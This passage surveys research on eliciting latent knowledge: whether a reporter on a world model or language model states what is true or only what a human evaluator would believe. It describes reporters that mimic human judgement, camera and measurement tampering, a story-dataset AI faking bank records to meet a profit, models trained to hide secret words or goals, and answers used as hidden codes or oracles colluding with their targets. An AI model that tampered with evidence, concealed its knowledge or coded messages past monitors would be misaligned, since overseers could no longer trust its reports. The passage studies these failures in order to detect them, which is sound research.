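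The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a more thorough person who checks for all hundred flaws. It errs only when the world model has also failed to detect the trick, and in those cases the direct translator errs too. The two reporters differ only on plans that exploit something no person knows, such as an undiscovered effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory. This difference matters a great deal for a vault run by a superhuman planner, but less for a robot arm, because anyone beside the table would recognise a blow from it.

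AI assistants could help people discover such effects and label harder cases. But even if the assistants were honest, training a network to predict may take much less compute than finding an explanation people can follow. Christiano and colleagues compare a future protein-folding network with a system that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. The second system might take far more compute to train. The labels would then not cover all the information in the world model.

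Imitative generalisation tries to close this gap by searching for a better human picture of the world. It chooses the change $\Delta$ that maximises

$$\ln P_H(\text{data} \mid \Delta) + \ln P_H(\Delta)$$

The first term measures how well people, with AI help, would predict the recordings after adopting the change. The second measures how plausible they found the change beforehand. People then use the improved picture to label new cases.

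This fails if there is an ontology mismatch, meaning that the model and people divide the world into different things. The picture that predicts best might contain no vases or hands, only quantities that people have no words for. People who adopted it could predict the camera images very well and still be unable to tell whether the hand was hurt. Christiano and colleagues think people might recognise the right correspondence if they studied such a picture for long enough, but training requires a rule for recognising it, and nobody has written one.

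Developers could train the reporter on labels from a simulator, which do not depend on human judgement. The Alignment Research Center objects that the reporter could still learn to report the model's beliefs in simulation but predict human answers on real footage, unless the simulations were far more realistic than developers can make them.

### Penalties on the reporter

A penalty $R$ enters the reporter's loss with a weight $\lambda$:

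$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda R$$

If two reporters fit the labels equally well, training that finds the minimum picks the one with the smaller penalty.

**Complexity.** A developer could penalise the sum of the reporter's squared weights, hoping that a translator has less to store than a human simulator. But as the Game of Life example showed, the translator can be more complex. To count the people in a room, for instance, it might have to identify atoms from fields, molecules from atoms and bodies from molecules.

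**Computation time.** Training could favour reporters that need less computation. The world model has already computed what happens, so a translator might only need to look up the answer, while a human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning. But the lookup is also slow if the answer is spread over trillions of variables. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample weaker than the others, because a developer might find training cases where the human's reasoning takes a great deal of computation to reproduce. They add that some hard cases wouldn't help. For instance, both reporters might fail on encrypted text.

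**Working with many world models.** This proposal penalises a reporter by the logarithm of the number of world models it works with. A translator is specific to one model. If it detects the diamond by checking whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, it produces nonsense on a model that stores other things there. A human simulator needs only the video, so it works with any model that represents the video in the same place, and its penalty is larger. A developer could estimate the penalty by searching for a simpler model with which the same reporter still gives plausible answers.

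A human simulator can escape the penalty by spot-checking the world model and giving nonsense answers if anything has changed, so that it works with only one model. This check adds little complexity if the model is simple to describe, like a vast simulation of atoms that obey a few laws. The penalty also relies on the video having a fixed place. A joint-embedding model predicts no video and encodes "looks broken" in its latent just as it encodes "breaks", so a reporter of either may depend equally on that one model.

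**Inconsistency across inputs.** Suppose an innocuous-looking computer operation leads to camera tampering 49% of the time, and the vault stops the robber 1% of the time. The diamond then appears safe in about half of all cases. People don't know that the operation leads to tampering, and before seeing the footage they consider tampering and a successful defence equally unlikely. A human simulator therefore splits the cases in which the diamond looks safe evenly between the two explanations. Over all cases, it gives tampering a probability of 25%, a safe diamond 25%, and both together well under 1%, whereas independent events with those probabilities would coincide 6% of the time. A direct translator reports 49%, 1% and 0.5%, as expected for independent events. A developer could penalise the suspicious negative correlation in the human simulator's answers.

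A human simulator could learn to adjust its answers until such correlations disappear. To adjust them in the right direction, it needs a model somewhat better than the human one, which could still be far smaller than the world model. Christiano and colleagues consider this argument far from conclusive and think some consistency check might still make honest answers the easiest to compute.

### Reading only early computation

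Another penalty uses the order in which the world model computes things. The model produces the predicted video last, so a reporter that depends on the video is suspect. The penalty counts both the reporter's own computation and all the computation needed to produce its inputs. In an imagined rollout, this roughly means penalising every step the model has to compute before the reporter can answer.

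Suppose the arm knocks the vase off the table at step 3, behind a tray, and a shard slides into view at step 8. A translator can answer "broken" after step 3, but a human simulator has to wait until step 8 to determine whether a viewer will notice, so it incurs a larger penalty. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a theft behind a fake screen that later rips.

Now suppose the tray blocks the view from step 2 onwards, but whether the vase survives depends on how the arm swings past it at step 6. After step 2, the model can already work out that a viewer will see nothing wrong and believe the vase is intact. Consider a reporter that answers "intact" as soon as it can show either that the vase survives or that the viewer will believe it does. For an intact vase, its stopping time is

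$$T = \min(T_{\text{fact}},\; T_{\text{belief}}) \le T_{\text{fact}}$$

so it never needs more steps than a translator.

Take 100 training plans, all correctly labelled. In 95 of them the view is clear, and both the fact and the belief are settled at step 6. In the other five, the tray blocks the view and the vase happens to survive. Both reporters match every label, but the translator needs six steps on average and the shortcut needs

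$$\frac{95 \times 6 + 5 \times 2}{100} = 5.8$$

If looking for the shortcut takes less than 0.2 steps per plan, the penalty favours the wrong reporter. When the vase later breaks behind the tray, that reporter answers "intact" at step 2. In the original example, a robber first tampers with the camera and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice.

Looking at the floor would again expose the mistake, but that doesn't work for harms nobody can check. Christiano and colleagues also point out that the shortcut reporter still has to translate the facts in some cases. They hope to use imitative generalisation to have people learn the reporter's task, so that they can extract the part that translates and then discard the shortcut.

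Entrants in the prize round varied the penalty by limiting how many of the model's internal numbers the reporter reads, or by hiding a random subset of them. Both variants have the same problem whenever the reporter needs fewer numbers to predict what people will believe than to determine what is true. Another variant compresses the latent until nobody can reconstruct the video from it, but the most efficient compression might keep only what a human would conclude.

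For practical use, Christiano and colleagues suggest training many reporters with different penalties and data, and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. Only one reporter then has to detect the tampering, but false alarms accumulate across reporters, as they do across repeated checks.

### What the prize round added

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. It paid out $274,000, including honourable mentions. Each prize-winning proposal overcame the counterexamples listed so far, but the Center then described a new counterexample to each family of winners.

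Many entrants proposed rewarding a reporter for distinguishing situations that look the same on camera, which a translator does and a human simulator does not. But a reporter can also earn this reward by using the latent as a random seed. Suppose a person watching the footage would put the chance of a hidden blow at 0.2%. The reporter scrambles the latent's digits into a number between 0 and 1 and answers "hit" if the number is below 0.002. Its answers then vary between situations with identical footage, and it answers "hit" as often as a human would expect, but its answers are unrelated to whether a blow occurred.

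A more promising idea was to reward answers that help another AI, such as one that has to guess the world model's internal numbers from those answers. Random answers are hard to use. But a reporter could also help by sending a code, either by varying its wording or by answering arbitrarily wherever people are unsure. Restricting it to short, mutually consistent answers makes this harder. Yet when someone may have tampered with the camera, the footage leaves many details open, including whether there was any tampering, and the reporter can use its answers about those details as its code.

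The knowledge bottleneck builds the same idea into the world model. One network reads the observations and answers questions in ordinary language, and another must predict the rest of the video using only those answers. If the answers include only what a human would notice, predictions that depend on subtler details get worse. But the networks can again develop a code, or the predicting network can query the first for the input itself. Penalising long or unpredictable answers makes both less likely, but may also make the predictions worse.

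Three other prizewinning approaches relied on changes to the world or the model:

- **Continuity.** A thief raises a fake screen faster and faster until it goes up between two frames. A translator's answers hardly change between the last visible attempt and the first invisible one, whereas a human simulator's answer flips. However, similar latents can represent very different situations, just as inserting "not" reverses a sentence.
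- **Interventions.** Abram Demski proposed making the smallest change to the latent that turns the reporter's answer into "stolen", running the model onward and checking whether its other answers fit. This turns the kind of edit that tested Othello-GPT into a training signal. A reporter could cheat by treating a tiny edit as a coded instruction to pretend.
- **A sequence of reporters.** A developer could train a translator for a simple model and update it as the model grows. If the model acquires a wholly new way of predicting, adding a human simulator for that part may be easier than learning a new translation.

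### The nearest trials on real networks

Most of this work is theoretical, apart from experiments on how trained reporters generalise. Engineers routinely penalise large weights in real networks, but usually to prevent overfitting. For language models, researchers have trained a system closely related to the prize idea of guessing a model's internal numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a pair of networks, a verbaliser that describes an activation (the language-model counterpart of a latent) in English and a reconstructor that tries to recover the activation from the description.

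The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning and receives a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original activation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the verbaliser sampled eight descriptions for each activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes another term that keeps the verbaliser's wording close to its initial style. The reward does not use human labels, so it does not directly favour a human simulator.

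It doesn't guarantee true descriptions either. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can. If the verbaliser swapped "safe" and "unsafe" everywhere and the reconstructor swapped them back, the score would be the same. Denamganaï also tested whether a reader of the descriptions could pick out the true account of a conversation from versions with one or two claims altered. A language model reading the descriptions scored 12% for one monitored model and about 25% for another, on a scale where 0% is the score with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking. With the conversation itself, it scored 92–100%.

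A private code was not the main cause, since for one model a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbaliser did no worse. Training rewards a description for identifying its activation, which it can do even when some details are wrong. In another test, a hint in the prompt sometimes caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect when this happened from the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. These tests involve language models and no reporter trained on harm labels, so they cover only part of the prize proposal. They do show that an answer's usefulness to another network is a poor guide to whether it is true.

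### An interpretation that makes the teacher right

The swapped words illustrate a broader objection, that even a reporter guaranteed to translate the latent may assign it the wrong meanings. Training checks only that the teacher's answers are true under some interpretation of the latent, and a large latent allows a great many interpretations. V-JEPA 2's latent has 360,448 numbers per frame, so with 10,000 labelled frames in general position, a single weighted sum of those numbers can match any set of yes-or-no labels, including random ones.

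Held-out cases would expose the coin flips, but not an interpretation that reproduces the teacher's consistent mistakes. In the extreme case, the reporter predicts the teacher's answer and then finds an interpretation of the latent that makes that answer true, so it answers like a human simulator even though it has the form of a translator.

One proposal is to train the reporter on specialists' analyses of small parts of the network, which trace each concept from when it first appears in training. The reporter would then use the model's structure, but it would also reproduce the specialists' consistent errors. Christiano and colleagues expect the difficulty to persist, because specialists also need a rule for choosing between interpretations when a human concept is a very complicated function of the network.

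### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 to build a predictor, called Scientist AI, that would be honest by design, instead of adding a reporter to an existing model. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes it as a system that forms theories about the world without acting on it and can check the actions other AI systems recommend. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest version of the proposal.

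The design separates what people say from what is true. If a labeller marks a hand as unhurt, the training data record that the labeller wrote "the hand is unhurt". The statement itself is a separate hidden variable, and the predictor estimates the probability that it is true. A network called the Explainer proposes further hidden statements that might account for the data.

The previous section's example of the arm shows how this could help. The chance of a blow there was about 0.2% when the footage showed nothing wrong. If the arm's motors also record a jolt that is 100 times as likely after a blow as without one, whatever the labeller wrote, the odds of a blow rise to about 0.2, a probability of 17%. The answer to a question about what the labeller wrote would still be "unhurt".

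Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, and a guardrail blocks outputs whose predicted harm is too high. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a predictor that is dangerous despite the guardrail:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours some over others, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can increase that share. If the share were one in a million and training could raise it a hundredfold, the bound would be one in 10,000. The paper argues that both factors are small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors that training does not reward. The bound does not cover harm from honest mistakes.

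The paper gives requirements for converting raw sources into the two kinds of statement, but no finished algorithm. It also acknowledges that the design does not fully solve ELK, since the network could hold beliefs that never appear in its statements.

Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to Scientist AI. Their impossibility theorem assumes an evaluator who scores the answers and a training method that does not favour any agent over an equally successful one. Scientist AI has no such evaluator, and its training loss is meant to have a single minimum, the correct probabilities given the data and the prior. So whether the theorem applies depends on whether the data and the prior also determine what the hidden statements mean.

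Bengio and colleagues assume that hidden facts will explain the data better than human opinions do, an assumption they treat as testable. If every record of the hand came from people watching the same camera, "a careful viewer would call the hand unhurt" could explain their labels better than "the hand is unhurt". Motor readings and reports from the person who was hit would favour an explanation based on the hand's actual condition, because a viewer's opinion does not explain them.

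## Experiments on which answer reporters learn

To study how often training produces a human simulator instead of a direct translator, researchers build cases in which the truth and the evaluator's view differ. They withhold the true answers during training, then use them to check which kind of reporter training produced. In the main experiments, the reporter reads a language model's activations, and the situation is a piece of text or code instead of a camera image.

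### A vault written in code

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the diamond vault into short Python programs. Each program puts a diamond in a list called the vault, then runs a few actions by a protector and a few by a robber. Three checks then test whether anything in the vault is as shiny as a diamond, whether anything is as hard as one, and whether the vault's printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber takes the diamond, but all three checks still pass because a rock of the same hardness stays behind and the protector has overwritten the shininess and printed-contents checks so that they always pass.

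The training data consisted of 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. The trusted programs used only simple actions that cannot fool the checks, so their results were always right. The untrusted programs could also use harder actions. In 40% of them, all the checks passed and the diamond was there, and in another 10% all the checks passed even though the diamond was missing. The checks were therefore wrong for one in five of the untrusted programs that passed them all, and nothing in the training data showed which ones.

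The main measure was the real-versus-fake AUROC, the chance that a reporter gives a higher score to a program that keeps the diamond than to one that only appears to. A reporter that predicted the checks perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.5, because it would give both programs the same score.

Roger and colleagues trained a small code model to predict the checks. They then tried several methods of getting truthful answers from it without using any true answers about untrusted programs. The paper's text gives scores for three of these methods.

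| Method | How it works | Real-versus-fake AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for evidence of tampering | Separates untrusted programs whose checks disagree from trusted programs | 0.93 |
| "Dirtiness" probe | Separates untrusted programs that pass every check from trusted ones that do | 0.91 |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | Stops training the model's overall verdict on untrusted programs that pass every check | 0.89 |

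The first method relies on failed tampering, where somebody fools one of the three checks but not the others, so the results conflict. A probe that recognises these cases may also recognise tampering that fooled all three. These scores are far above 0.5, but Roger and colleagues contradict themselves on how close the methods come to a probe trained on the true answers. They write in their results section that no method comes close, but in their summary table that four do. The code may also contain giveaways. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, the methods did about as well as before, which suggests that the model mostly picked up patterns in how the programs were generated.

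A second dataset consisted of stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit and may fake its bank records instead. Probes trained on correct labels for simple, trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they ranked successful fakes above real profits. This is the failure Christiano and colleagues worry about, although the cause could just be writing style, since the trusted stories were all in very simple English.

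In one variant of the stories, an added passage stated whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe for evidence of tampering, which had done best on the original stories, failed on this variant. Roger and colleagues suggest that it had learned to detect whether the auditor would find evidence instead of whether any tampering took place. They partly avoided this by training a whole model to recognise tampering without first training it to predict the auditor's findings, and some versions scored 0.90 to 0.95. They think that learning to predict the findings made the model attend to what the auditor would notice. A world model trained to predict camera images may have the same tendency, because the images it has to predict depend on whether a breakage will be visible.

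### Models with built-in errors

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built the errors into the model, rather than into the checks as the researchers did in the vault programs. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which produced 96 models. These learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model had to accept a sum for Bob only if the first digit was one too high. For 23 + 45, it accepted 78 and rejected 68.

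The researchers fitted linear probes only on Alice's prompts, where the true answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to read either one. On Bob's prompts, the two differ. The model's output is analogous to a world model's predicted footage, which also matches the truth in every training case and differs from it later.

The probes mostly followed the truth. The best kind closed 89% of the gap between a probe that reads Bob's wrong answers and one that reads the right answers. In the hardest test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe's AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for reading Bob's answers and 0.87 for reading the right ones, so it closed about three quarters of the gap.

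Probes on the middle layers usually reported the truth, while some on later layers reported the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer at which a probe does nearly as well as it does at the best layer. The difference between layers supports the idea behind penalising reporters that depend on late computation, though they did not train a reporter with such a penalty.

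The result is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. A probe fitted to true labels on Bob's prompts was almost as accurate as one on Alice's (0.862 against 0.867), so the models still encoded the right answers almost in full. A world model may not encode a hidden breakage. The fine-tuning also changed the models only slightly, and retraining all of a model's weights instead reduced the best method's share of the gap from 76% to 69%.

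### Probes trained without labels

If human labels may be wrong, one response is to train the probe without any. The best-known method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It takes a question such as whether cats are mammals and gives the language model two versions, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". The probe assigns them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ and minimises

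$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second requires one of them to be close to zero. The hope was that few features other than truth would have this structure.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can give a probe zero loss. If a feature $h$ is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, setting $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ makes both terms of the loss zero. This works when $h$ is the truth, but also when $h$ is whether the question has an even number of letters. The loss is therefore no lower for the truth than for any other such feature, and the probe learns whichever one training reaches first.

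In their experiments, they asked a language model whether film reviews were positive and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised probes classified the reviews correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word perfectly.

In the next experiment, a character named Alice gave a random opinion of each review, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than the tone of the review. The reporter may have learned someone else's view. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe could instead have detected whether two words matched, because the prompt contained both Alice's verdict and the proposed answer.

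A third experiment is harder to explain that way. The prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and so always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. She had not yet given an answer for the text being classified. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, and almost half of them gave the wrong answer Alice would give for texts about companies while classifying other topics well. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic.

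Logistic regression on true labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations encoded the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency tests to have the same problem, because another person's beliefs are also consistent, and representing them can help a model predict text.

Mallen and colleagues found that CCS had one advantage, which was that its probes rarely switched to Bob's answers. However, the probes were less accurate overall and closed only 54% of the gap in the hardest test. The main reason to train without labels is to be able to use unlabelled cases, but training the probes on all the questions, including those nobody could label, reduced this figure to 15%.

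### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, replaced the simple yes-or-no test with a much richer kind of consistency. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid x_i,\, D_{-i}) - I(D)$$

The sum measures how well the language model predicts each label $y_i$ from all the other labelled examples, $D_{-i}$. The second term, $I(D)$, counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both marked as true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with a few random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, usually keeping a change only if it raises the score. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

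One task was to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. Human labellers were right 60% of the time on 100 test pairs, and the model trained on its own labels was right 80%. The table compares accuracy after training on true labels with accuracy under the two unsupervised methods.

| Task | True labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | – |
| Correct solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
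| Questions about common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |

The gender result shows that a model can do better without human labels when people are bad at a task. It is weaker evidence about hidden harm, because the labellers were not looking at evidence that pointed to the wrong answer. The misconceptions result is closer to hidden harm. Labels that marked popular beliefs as true would also have been fairly coherent, but the search still found the truth. However, these questions may have been in the model's pretraining data, which Wen and colleagues could not check.

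They also designed a task to make ICM fail. The "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. ICM can find a concept only if it already stands out to the model, given the description the model receives.

This limits what ICM could do for the robot arm. Labels for "the vase is broken" would be consistent and easy to predict from one another, but so would labels for "a viewer of the footage would call the vase broken." Coherence alone gives no reason to prefer the first set, so which set ICM chooses depends on which concept stands out more.

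### When something stands out more than the truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested that dependence directly in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They compared CCS and other unsupervised probes, several ways of prompting a model, and easy-to-hard training, which trains a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger and then tests it on a harder task. In place of ICM, they used a prompting method that has similar accuracy but needs less compute. It repeatedly gives the model its own earlier answers as examples. They ran the experiments on two sizes of Llama 3.1.

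In the first dataset, the model had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem from two options. The researchers added an irrelevant feature to one randomly chosen solution. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with that solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. An opinion thus affected accuracy far more than a change in style did, which is a problem if a reporter is meant to ignore what people think.

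The second dataset, LIAR, consists of political statements labeled for accuracy and for political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's answers matched leaning better than accuracy. When the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly all of them still matched leaning better. The only exceptions were combinations of many probes, built from the directions in which the activations vary most. In a third dataset, of comments from a news site, the prompt asked whether comments were sexually explicit. For all the methods but one, the answers matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

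Two further tests address problems an injury reporter would also face. Harm is rare, so the researchers trained on sequences of computer commands of which 99% or 100% were safe and tested whether the methods could detect malicious ones. Only easy-to-hard training on the larger model exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, and it did not use the unbalanced data. It reached 0.87 on the larger model and 0.67 on the smaller one.

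The other test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and uncertain scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the maths, where 50% means equal confidence about both. No method reached 60%. A reporter that also gave confident answers without a basis for them could do so about a hand behind the vase, even if the latent contained no information about it.

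They tried combining many probes, and training one probe on both easy labels and the CCS loss. Each remedy helped in some tests, but neither helped reliably. They warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because developers would use these methods where nobody has true labels to check them against. The datasets are somewhat artificial, and the comparison did not include methods that retrain the whole model.

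### Readers that answer in words

Some newer readers accept any question, unlike a probe, which answers one fixed question. LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a commercial language model generates the training data by writing a prompt that gives the target model some trait, a question about the trait, and the answer. The reader must then answer the question from the activations alone.

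Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such readers on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the activations they received. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation. Early in the oracle's computation, the method adds the target's activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at that position, scaled to the same length:

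$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The most interesting tests used models that conceal information. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to give hints about a word without ever stating it. The word appeared neither in the prompt nor in the training data. On 20 models of this kind, the activation oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On models that follow a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. But the prompt contained that instruction in encoded form, so an oracle that recovered the prompt might have decoded it without reading anything else about the model. The secret-word result is therefore better evidence that the oracle can read more than the prompt, although the oracle usually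 failed to name the word.

### Reading the model or guessing from its input

Almost every training example for these readers has an answer that someone could work out from the target model's text. A reader can therefore learn either to read what the target computed or to reconstruct the text and answer from its own knowledge. A reader that does the latter works like a human simulator, except that it uses its own knowledge instead of a human's.

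Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) checked whether earlier tests could tell these apart in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* The tests used questions about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The researchers gave the questions to readers with access to activations and to an ordinary copy of the same model that saw only the text.

| Reader | Average score, Llama 3 | Average score, Ministral |
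|---|---|---|
| LatentQA-trained, sees activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Untrained (Patchscopes), sees activations | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary model, sees only the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Access to activations gave no advantage overall. The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations and passed its reconstruction to an ordinary model. This method scored 0.82 on currencies, against 0.79 for the LatentQA reader, but only 0.76 on athletes' sports, against 0.84. Reconstruction may therefore not explain all of the LatentQA reader's performance.

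High scores on such questions therefore don't show that a reader has read the target's knowledge. Li and colleagues also ran a controlled test in which the reader had knowledge that the target lacked. The reader often made up an answer from its own knowledge.

The two explanations are especially hard to separate for activation oracles. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that the oracle and its target are usually the same model with different small add-ons, so both have learned nearly the same facts. Testing the oracle on secrets that only the target has learned avoids this problem.

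When an oracle doesn't mention a concept, it is also hard to tell whether the activations lack the concept or the oracle can't name it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts and measures these two possibilities separately. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses an oracle to check whether a model with a hidden goal answered truthfully, but uses ordinary probes for its other tests. Oracles take far more compute to run than probes, and because an oracle shares so much with the model it inspects, the two might collude.

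### A comparable test for world models

It is unclear whether anyone has run an experiment like these on a video or robot world model. The camera-only filter by Kim and colleagues, which learned to avoid visible damage instead of overheating, comes fairly close. But testing which answer a reporter learns requires a latent that contains the hidden fact, and the camera gave the filter no true reading of the temperature.

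A simulator could provide one. The world model of the table could receive images from two cameras, while the labels came from only one. The trusted examples would be movements in clear view of the labelling camera, and the untrusted ones would include vases that break outside its view. A probe fitted to the simulator's true outcomes would first confirm that the latent encodes the hidden breakages. The researchers would then train a second probe on the trusted labels alone and measure how often it scores a hidden breakage higher than an intact vase. A direct translator would nearly always do so, while a human simulator would do no better than chance.

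CCS and ICM would not carry over to most robot world models, which cannot process written statements. The probe for evidence of tampering could, because it needs only a set of sensors that sometimes disagree, such as two cameras and a force sensor. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes varying the stated quality of oversight while training a language model, then asking the model for the answer an ideal evaluator would give. For the arm, the developer could note which sensors each training label was based on, then ask the reporter for a label based on perfect sensors. The reporter might still answer as the best-equipped labeller in its training data would, and so fail to report any blow that labeller would miss.
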